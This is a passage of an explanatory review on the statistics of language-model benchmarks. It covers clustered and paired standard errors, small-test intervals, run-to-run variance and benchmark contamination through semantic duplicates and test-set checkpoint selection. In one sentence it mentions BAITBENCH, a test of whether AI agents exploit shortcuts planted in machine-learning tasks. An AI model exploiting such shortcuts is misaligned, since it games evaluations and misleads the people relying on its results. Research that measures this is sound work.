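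| Templates × questions from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary interval contains the pool score | Interval from resampling whole templates contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

All four tests have 100 questions, and the ordinary confidence interval has nearly the same width for each. For the test built from ten templates, the interval fails to contain the true value about half the time.

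The correlation depends on the benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python projects, Qiu found that the project typically explains only about 3% of the variation in results. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

The error also depends on which templates the claim covers. If the team's program has only these 40 templates, and the team claims only that its models do better when those templates are filled with new numbers, the template part of the error disappears. In Qiu's full formula, the template term is multiplied by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of templates in the test and T is the number that exist. For the broader claim about word problems, T is practically unlimited, so the factor is close to 1.

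Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the correlations in the data, so a team doesn't have to guess ρ. To calculate the standard error, the team subtracts the mean from every score, adds up the results within each template, and squares the 40 totals. It then takes the square root of the sum of those squares and divides by n. If the mean is 68%, a correct answer contributes +0.32 to its template's total and a wrong one −0.68. A template with five correct answers totals 1.6, which squares to 2.56, five times what the answers would contribute if squared separately. A template with three right and two wrong totals −0.4 and contributes only 0.16, because the answers partly cancel. The standard error is therefore larger when the answers within a template tend to be all right or all wrong.

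The correction for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that it raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

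The team mainly wants to know about the six-point gain. Suppose one trained model gets exactly 68%, or 136 correct answers, and the original model gets 124. If the two models had taken different tests of 200 independent questions, the variances of their scores would add. The standard error of the difference would be √(3.4² + 3.3²), or 4.8 points, and the 95% interval for the gain would run from −3 to 15 points.

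But they took the same test, so an unusually easy set of questions would have helped both. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores question by question and calculating the standard error of those differences. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, has a difference of zero. If training fixed b questions and broke c others, then

SE = √( (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ) / √n.

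Suppose training fixed 22 questions and broke 10. The net gain is 12 questions and the standard error is 2.8 points, so the interval, 0.5 to 11.5 points, excludes zero. If training had fixed 42 and broken 30, the net gain would still be 12, but the standard error would be 4.2 points and the interval would include zero. A reader who sees only "62%" and "68%" can't tell these cases apart, so a paper should report b and c, or publish the results for each question.

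Wang made this comparison for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on many benchmarks and found a rule of thumb for readers who don't have those results. When each model answers once, the paired standard error is usually about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model. On 200 independent questions that is 3.3 points, so a gain needs to be about 6.5 points to be significant, slightly more than the team's six.

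Paired differences can still be correlated within a template, because training may fix or break a template's questions together. Miller recommends applying the clustered formula to the differences. If they also have a within-template correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.8 points and the interval becomes −3.5 to 15.5, which cancels the whole benefit of pairing in this example.

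Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. With paired differences, no noise from sampled answers and fairly typical assumptions about difficulty, a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. Detecting a six-point difference would take about 242. The team has the equivalent of 67 independent questions, so it could detect only differences of about 11 points or more at least 80% of the time.

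### When the normal approximation fails

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation. If a model gets all 20 questions right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width. If it gets 28 out of 30 right, the interval runs from 84% to 102%.

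To find out how common such failures are, they simulated tests with known true accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The normal intervals contained it less often than they should have, as did intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test's own questions.

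Two methods did well even on the smallest tests. The Wilson interval contains the true accuracies that would make the observed score unsurprising, given the spread each of those accuracies would produce. For 28 out of 30, it runs from 79% to 98%. The other method, which is Bayesian, starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the results. After s correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval is its middle 95%. Both methods take a line or two of code. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, never falls below its stated coverage but is wider than necessary.

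Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups of five, like the team's, with between 2 and 60 groups. Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group had the right coverage at every test size. The Bayesian method also did best in paired comparisons on small tests.

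The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true accuracies come from the same uniform distribution it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on the smallest tests, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

The objection makes little difference to the team's result of 136 out of 200. If the questions are treated as independent, the Wilson interval is 61.2% to 74.1%, almost the same as the normal interval. The objection matters more for scores near 0% or 100%, for small tests like AIME'24, and for grouped questions, since 40 templates is a small number even if 200 questions isn't. It also matters when a result is close to the significance threshold. For the 22 fixed and 10 broken questions, the normal approximation gives p = 0.03, but the exact probability that 32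 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly is 0.0501, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Qiu suggests another remedy for tests with few templates, which is to estimate ρ from earlier results on other templates and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This brought coverage to between 93% and 98%, even with ten templates. Another option is a mixed model, which estimates how much templates vary.

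### Letting a model answer more than once

When a model's answers vary, the team can reduce the variance by averaging K answers to each question. Miller considers a test where the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With one answer per question, a third of the variance comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from variation in the model's answers. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. In Miller's example with two models and 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

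Averaging works particularly well with pairing. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models scoring 50% must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing and with only one answer per question. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against removing answering noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. In the example above, a model that picked the likelier answer every time would be always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. This would triple the variance from the choice of questions, which averaging repeated answers cannot reduce. The model would also behave differently from the one people use.

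Hochlehnert and colleagues measured answering noise by running nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times on each of three mathematics tests, changing only the seed for answering. The tests were AIME'24 (30 questions), AMC'23 (40 questions) and MATH500. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with scores varying most on the two small tests.

The upper figure is hard to believe as a standard deviation. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 30 questions can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and the highest value for AIME'24 in the same paper's later re-evaluations is 8.9. The upper figure may instead be the range from the lowest score to the highest. Even with the lower figure of five points, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about seven points, so a six-point gain between single evaluations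 on AIME'24 means very little.

Hochlehnert and colleagues advise averaging at least ten evaluations on tests this small, because averages of two were still unstable and averages of ten were much steadier. If single evaluations have a standard deviation of five points, the average of ten has a standard error of 1.6 points.

They also varied things that papers often don't report:

- Hardware. The same model on five computing clusters differed by up to eight points on AIME'24, and another by up to six. Some of this may be leftover answering noise. If each cluster's score averages ten evaluations with a standard deviation of six points, five such averages would span about four points by chance.
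- Software. Two evaluation programs gave one model the same score, 26.6%, but gave another 22.2% and 17.7%. With three seeds each, that difference could be chance.
- Answering settings. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top_p, which limits the choice to the likelier words, moved them by up to eight. Higher temperatures gave better but less stable scores.
- Prompt and length. Leaving out the chat format that a model had learned lowered its score, and so did cutting off long answers.

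Both models in a comparison need the same hardware and software, because averaging over answering seeds can't correct for differences that favour one model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature and top_p that suit each model, then keeping them fixed across tests.

Under these rules, they re-evaluated published models. Several were versions of the same small DeepSeek model, trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten evaluations, including results on AIME'25, the next year's exam.

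| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, which disappeared here. Many other claimed gains on AIME'24 were no larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of the baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most of these methods don't meaningfully improve on the baseline, and that only DeepScaleR shows robust gains across benchmarks.

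That spread is the right standard for a single evaluation, since the untrained baseline could have reached the same score by luck. It is too strict for scores averaged over ten evaluations. STILL-3 beats the baseline by six points on AIME'24, with a standard error of 2.3, so random variation in the sampled answers alone is unlikely to explain the difference. STILL-3 is probably better on those 30 questions, but it leads by only 1.7 points on AIME'25.

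LIMR is a clearer example of the limits of repeated answers. It scored ten points above its baseline on AIME'24 (30.7% against 20.7%) but slightly below it on AIME'25 (7.8% against 8.7%). Ten evaluations are enough to establish the AIME'24 gain, but they can't show whether it extends beyond that exam's 30 questions. OpenThinker, which learned from written-out reasoning, gained over 18 points on each exam. Each of these models comes from a single training run, so the comparison doesn't account for variation between runs.

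*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) later found similar instability with more repeats. It tested 10 reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model or searching through its answers) and 12 models, with 30 runs each on six tasks. On HotpotQA, a question-answering task, the best strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat the second-best in 88%. If scores are normally distributed, averaging three runs of each strategy would raise the chance of picking the better one from 77% to about 90%, and averaging ten would raise it to about 99%.

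The variation also remained at temperature zero, and in several cases the spread was as wide as at 0.7. Turning sampling off therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answers twice. Potatmitis and colleagues suspect that the variation comes partly from how providers batch requests. Better prompts and better code for extracting answers raised the average scores but didn't change the spread.

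### Runs, questions or repeated answers

The team now has three sources of uncertainty, and each shrinks with a different kind of effort. With R training runs, N independent questions and K answers per question, the variance of the average is roughly

Var ≈ σ²(run)/R + σ²(item)/N + σ²(answer)/(R × N × K).

Here σ²(run) is the variance in true accuracy between runs, σ²(item) is the variance between questions, and σ²(answer) is the variance between one model's answers to the same question. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) includes a fourth term because different questions can be hard for different runs. This term shrinks as R × N grows, but not as K grows. It covers the independent mistakes that Jordan found in image classifiers, so adding questions averages them out.

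Asking more questions can't reduce the first term, because it doesn't depend on N. If the team asked ten million questions and learned that the true accuracies of its three models were exactly 65%, 67% and 72%, the 95% interval for the recipe would still be 68% ± 9 percentage points. On a benchmark called nq, Wang found that models that differed only in their training seed had significantly different scores more often than noise from the questions and sampled answers would explain.

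To decide what to buy next, the team has to estimate the terms. Say the true gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, and single answers vary with one of 35 points (counting the fourth term as part of this). Assume also that the team has run the baseline often enough to ignore its answering noise. The variance between the three observed scores was 13. Of that, 35²/200, or about 6, comes from answering, which leaves 7 for real differences between runs. With a within-template correlation of 0.5, the item term is 25²/67. The variance of the average gain is then

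7/3 + 625/67 + 1,225/600 = 2.3 + 9.4 + 2.0 = 13.7,

and the standard error is 3.7 points. The table shows what the team could get by doubling the number of answers it collects, from 600 to 1,200.

| Use of the extra effort | Run term | Item term | Answer term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 9.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Two answers per question | 2.3 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Ten questions per template | 2.3 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
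| Six training runs | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 80 templates | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

New templates help most because the item term is the largest, and they require no further training. If the team wrote 80 more, for 160 in all, the item term would fall to 2.3, the same as the run term, and doubling the number of runs would then help as much as doubling the number of templates. A repeated answer takes some computation, a template takes someone's time, and a run takes a full training. The run term is also the least certain of the three, because σ(run) is estimated from only three scores. If the team cares only about these 200 questions, the item term drops out, and training more models becomes the best way to reduce the uncertainty.

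The largest source of variation differs from study to study. Reveron-Fonseca measured each source for small networks that learn to find a ball on a grid, using 30 training seeds for each of two designs and 64 test maps in place of questions. Detecting a five-point difference in success on those maps required 43 seeds. Evaluating each run three times instead of once reduced this only to 36, because most of the variation came from training. For a yes-or-no measure of whether a network had learned the task, most of the variation came from evaluation, so three evaluations per run reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a ten-point difference from 93 to 46.

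Estimating the difference between the two designs to within five points took 21 seeds for the fixed maps but 178 for new maps. With only 64 maps, no number of seeds was enough to estimate the weaker design's own score on new maps that precisely.

In Wang's comparisons, randomness in the sampled answers usually contributed most to the standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, nearly the same tasks were hard for two models trained from the same starting point, so the choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much as the sampled answers did. In that case, the best way to reduce the error is to sample more answers per task. Wang doesn't correct for related questions, though, and the choice of questions would contribute more on a test with five questions per template.

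## Why gains on a derived test set may not extend beyond it

Even if the six-point gain persists across more training runs and new templates, it may come from patterns in how the program answers, how the test is scored, or overlap between the training data and the test. These causes affect the results differently, so the team can check for them.

### Shared templates and generator habits

When one program generates both the training and the test problems, a model can learn the solution to each template and reuse it with new numbers. This is a form of data leakage. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, cites a survey of leakage by Kapoor and Narayanan. In the fields they surveyed, one of the most common forms was having samples from the same source in both the training and the test data.

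*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents improve with experience on business tasks, points out that better scores may only reflect template reuse if the training tasks demonstrate the procedure that the test requires. It also notes that when the training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement doesn't show that an agent can't learn, because it had nothing relevant to learn from. The benchmark therefore spreads individual rules across five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks.

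The team can check for template reuse by measuring the gain separately for each template. Reuse would produce a gain on templates that also appear in the training data, even with new numbers, but little or no gain on held-out templates.

A generator's wording can also have patterns that no list of templates reveals. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used 250 Greek mathematics problems translated by people and about 1,100 translated by a model from the same commercial family as the models that had written their training examples. Training on these reasoning examples seemed to lower their Qwen model's score on the human translations from 95.6% to 93.6%, but raise its score on the machine translations from 90.7% to 95.3%.

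The untrained model did worse on the machine translations than on the other set, while all three fine-tuned models did better. The two sets contain different problems, but a difference in difficulty alone can't explain this. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that fine-tuning had adapted the models to the translator's style of Greek. A search for copied questions would not have found this, because the training data shared the test set's style but not its questions.

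### Answer format

To get credit for a problem, a model has to solve it and write the answer in a form the scoring program can read. Suppose the team's original model solved 136 of the 200 problems but wrote 12 of those answers in a form the program couldn't read. It would score 62%, and training that taught it only the expected format would raise its score to 68%.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos first used a scorer that took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer. A model therefore lost the point if it gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one set of questions, this gave a fine-tuned model a spurious advantage of 29.8 points over the original model, which was wordier.

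Kirouane and Petrocheilos found another format effect in all 12 of their fine-tuned models. The models seemed to have lost ability on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked 300 of the same questions again and requested only a letter, the deficit became a 1.7-point advantage. Training more models would not have exposed the problem, because the format affected all of them in the same way. A letter-only format isn't always fairer, though. On logic questions, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

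A team can check for format effects by reporting how often each model fails to give its answer in the requested form and comparing scores on the answers that do comply. One of the released Greek models trailed its original by 9.6 points on mathematics (83.3% against 92.9%). Among answers with the requested final line, it scored 95.8% and the original scored 96.0%. This suggests that most of the gap came from format, although models may be more likely to skip the final line on questions that are hard for them, which would bias the comparison.

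### Errors in the answer key

A derived test set inherits the mistakes of its source. While making new versions of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, Spiesberger and colleagues found bugs in the reference solutions or tests of six out of 427 tasks (1.4%). That is too few to explain a large gain.

A template repeats such an error in every question it generates. If the formula in one of the team's 40 templates is wrong, the key has wrong answers for all five questions from that template, which are worth 2.5 points. The training problems from the same program contain the same mistake, so a trained model can learn to give the key's wrong answers, while the original model loses points for correct ones. The team would see a gain on that template, but anyone who solved its problems by hand would disagree with the key, and the trained model would score lower than the original on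 a test with a correct key.

The marking program can introduce errors too. Greek uses a full stop where English uses a comma in large numbers, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their program read such answers as decimals and marked five correct ones wrong. These errors changed scores on one subject by less than half a point, but they penalised models specifically for writing numbers the Greek way.

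### Test questions already in the training data

Training data sometimes contains the test questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos drew their logic test and some of their training data from the same pool, which they had assumed was reserved for testing. They later found that 175 of the 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Removing the overlapping questions changed the models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points, which suggests that some models had memorised much more than others.

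Overlap with the training data can also produce a small gain at one stage of training. Olmo 3 is a family of language models with public training data. One model's reported score on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, rose from 18% to 28.4% and then to 32.9% over three successive stages of training. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in the last stage's data and none in the previous stage's. They attribute the first increase to better reasoning and the final 4.5 points to the copies. The second attribution is plausible but untested, since the last stage could also have improved the model's reasoning. Olmo's developers have since corrected the data.

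If copies of the test questions were in the original model's pretraining data, they raise the baseline score as well as the final one. They then inflate the gain only if further training makes the memorised answers easier to retrieve. This matters because many recent papers start from models whose pretraining data is secret and test them on well-known sets such as MATH500.

Researchers without access to a model's training data can check whether its performance drops sharply when they change a question slightly. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) altered prompts to eight programming models in increasing steps, all small enough that a person would ignore them. For 19 benchmarks, they recorded the largest drop in performance between one step and the next. StarCoder's drops reached 0.8 on APPS, which was part of its training data, while a Qwen model's drops mostly stayed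 below 0.4.

A drop in performance on changed questions only suggests that the originals leaked into training data, because a model may also fail a changed question if it never understood that kind of problem well. Researchers have long worried that the bug collections CVEFixes and Defects4J leaked, but the drops on CVEFixes were below 0.1, and those on Defects4J were smaller than on other program-repair benchmarks. The bugs may never have leaked, or the models may have seen them and learned something more general.

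### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

A model can learn the solution to a test problem from a training problem that looks different. One MBPP task is to find the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. A problem in the Olmo data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a training problem a semantic duplicate.

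The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data (the material used after general pretraining) and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. A model converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar content. For each test problem and each of five training datasets, they took either the 100 closest training texts or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. A language model then judged whether each test problem and training text were duplicates, and a stronger model checked the pairs it had flagged.

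A search of the training data found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-competition tasks. Checking only the closest training text would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of CodeForces problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates. But the first judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as non-duplicates. If it accepted 5% of unrelated pairs, checking 100 of them would produce at least one false duplicate more than 99% of the time. The second check should have removed many of these errors, and about 40% of the sampled MBPP matches were duplicates, far more than such errors could explain. So duplicates of MBPP are clearly common, but the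 figure of 100% is less certain.

The definition is also broad, because it covers pairs in which the two problems looked different and only the algorithm was the same. These made up 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs. MBPP includes tasks as basic as sorting a dictionary by value or calculating the volume of a sphere, so any large collection of code will contain solutions to them.

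### Why standard filters miss them

Developers usually decontaminate their training data by deleting texts that share a long string with a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published decontamination procedures to the duplicate pairs they had found.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
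| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Olmo's developers had already filtered their data for overlaps, which may have removed some of the easiest duplicates before this test. The methods might therefore remove a larger share from unfiltered data. Still, a team that reports removing all 13-word overlaps has shown very little about semantic duplicates.

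Better filters are possible. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two classifiers on their judge's labels. On new pairs, these found 84% of the labelled CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP ones, with few false alarms. Some developers already compare items by meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a semantic assessment. Such checks are easier on a set this small than on trillions of words of pretraining text.

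### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To find out how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in each benchmark (the seen half), then tested it on the original questions from both halves. If the model only memorises, it should improve on the seen half alone, but if it learns something about the benchmark as a whole, it should improve on both. As a control, they also tested it on a separate benchmark from a similar field to see whether the improvement extended beyond the original benchmark.

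Spiesberger and colleagues made semantic duplicates of benchmark problems. MuSR has 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. A program builds a tree of facts for each mystery, and a language model turns the tree into a story, so they could make duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree, sometimes also changing facts that didn't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP they paraphrased the tasks and wrote alternative Python solutions.

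The table gives accuracy in percent. The controls are TrueDetective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
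| ZebraLogic, no extra training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The main evidence for shallow generalisation comes from the MuSR results. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, so the model had learned something that applied to mysteries it had never seen, but it did no better on TrueDetective. Training on the non-duplicate texts in the Olmo data that were closest to MuSR left the model's MuSR score between 65% and 69%, so a similar topic wasn't enough to produce the gain.

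The flat score on the control test, TrueDetective, is weak evidence, however, because guessing gives about 24% and Olmo 3 scored 28% before the extra training. The test may have been too hard to show an improvement in the model's reasoning. Some of the MuSR gain also depended on which model wrote the worked solutions used for training. Models reached about 86% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and about 82% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

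The ZebraLogic results don't fit the pattern. Training on exact copies raised scores on both halves, but semantic duplicates barely changed them, and combining all three changes lowered them by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles too different from the test puzzles. Olmo's earlier training data also contained about half the puzzles, so the "unseen" half wasn't truly unseen.

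The MBPP results show that such gains can extend beyond one benchmark. Training on exact copies raised scores by 17 points on seen tasks and only 2 on unseen ones, as expected from memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen half by 7 points and on HumanEval, the control, by nearly 12, more than on MBPP itself. The alternative solutions had a comment above every line of code, which perhaps taught the model something about programming in general. HumanEval has only 164 questions, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

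The standard errors in this experiment reflect the number of questions, not variation between training seeds. A 20-point gain is unlikely to be a seed effect, but the smaller differences on MBPP could be.

### A more realistic dose

Real training data contains far fewer duplicates than the data used in these experiments. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts are duplicates, then about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced this rate for MuSR by mixing four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, the models scored as follows on the 125 unseen mysteries.

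| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training with semantic duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points in all three models, compared with the same training without them. This consistency makes it less likely that the result is due to one lucky training run.

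The rate is realistic for each question, but all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The rate also comes from MBPP, whose tasks are common programming exercises, and the search found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data. The experiment shows how such a rate could affect scores on a benchmark like MuSR, but it doesn't measure how inflated published MuSR scores are.

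The Olmo result is also weaker than its final gap suggests, because more than half of that gap came from the model trained without duplicates getting worse. The models with and without duplicates scored about the same after five passes. Between the fifth and tenth passes, the model with duplicates gained 5.9 points, while the one without lost 6.4 and ended at 51%, which is no better than guessing between the two suspects in each mystery. The Qwen results don't have this problem, because those comparison models improved during training.

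### Choosing a model on the test set

Teams usually save several copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep one. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest test score biases that score upward, just as reporting only the best training run does. Choosing the prompt, learning rate or temperature by test score adds the same bias.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared checkpoints from 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points. They split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it but by only 0.05 on the others, so almost all of its advantage was due to chance.

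The bias is sometimes smaller relative to the gain. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares checkpoints chosen on the test set with checkpoints chosen on separate data, for six tasks in filtering unsafe or private text. Their scores differed by at most 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by less than 0.01 on five of the tasks. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found no inflation from choosing a checkpoint on the test prompts, using 200 random splits of those prompts. Choosing on the test set adds little bias when one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest, or when all of them score nearly the same.

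This kind of bias is easy to detect because the advantage shrinks on new questions, even ones from the same source. Gains from shared templates and semantic duplicates can persist on such questions. A team can also prevent the bias by fixing its selection rule in advance. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, does this by choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a separate set of generated questions that shares no items with its test benchmarks.

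### Over-memorisation

Two checkpoints with nearly the same score on one test set may still differ on others. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems derived from GSM8K and MATH. After three passes through the training data, the model scored 75.6% on GSM8K and averaged 60.2% on six mathematics tests from other sources. After ten passes, its GSM8K score was 76.4%, but its average on the other six tests had fallen to 58.1%.

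The warning sign was a rise in perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the model. The perplexity of GSM8K's reference solutions was more than four times higher after ten passes than after three. The model still reached the right answers, but it assigned low probability to valid solutions that differed from the ones it had learned. Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorisation. In ordinary overfitting, test accuracy would also have fallen.

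They also added short, harmless phrases such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together" after the GSM8K questions. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points for the model trained for three passes and by 4.0 points for the model trained for ten. The longer-trained model did worse with all four phrases.

The two-point average loss on other tests is less reliable than it seems. Nearly half of it comes from the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, on which the models scored 17.9% and 12.0%. Guessing would give 25%, so the models may have been failing to answer in the expected form. Without that test, the average loss is 1.2 points, and the longer-trained model did better on one test. Ruan and colleagues compared only one pair of checkpoints here, so another training seed could change a difference of this size.

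### Training on the test task

A model can also improve at a type of test without seeing any of the test's questions or duplicates of them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any training that draws on knowledge of how a model will be evaluated. Examples are adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data and choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

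They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers were starting to describe such practices. Larger amounts of pretraining computation generally produce better scores, so they fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model after accounting for computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

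Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for mathematics. The advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Scores still rose steadily with computation, so the models hadn't all hit a ceiling.

The researchers also created the advantage deliberately by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies led the others by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the lead disappeared after all the copies received further training on the task.

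In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed only the question format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, are usually scored by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage with this scoring, but they led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag when the prompt listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. Memorising the questions can't easily explain the difference, because the questions were the same in both formats and the newer models were better only when they were presented as multiple choice.

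The team could use control runs with ordinary training on similar word problems for the same purpose. If the controls also gain six points, practice at the task explains the result. The comparison can't show whether either set of models has improved on other kinds of problems.

### Whether practice on every useful task is enough

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as malpractice. They compare it to runners' altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers didn't ban and which became a standard way to prepare. In their view, developers will always use what they know about an evaluation, so a fair comparison should give every model the same preparation.

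Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more general objection to their own work, which is that developers may not need models that generalise far beyond their training data if they can include all common tasks in that data. Language models are already useful to many people, even if most of that usefulness comes from shallow generalisation.

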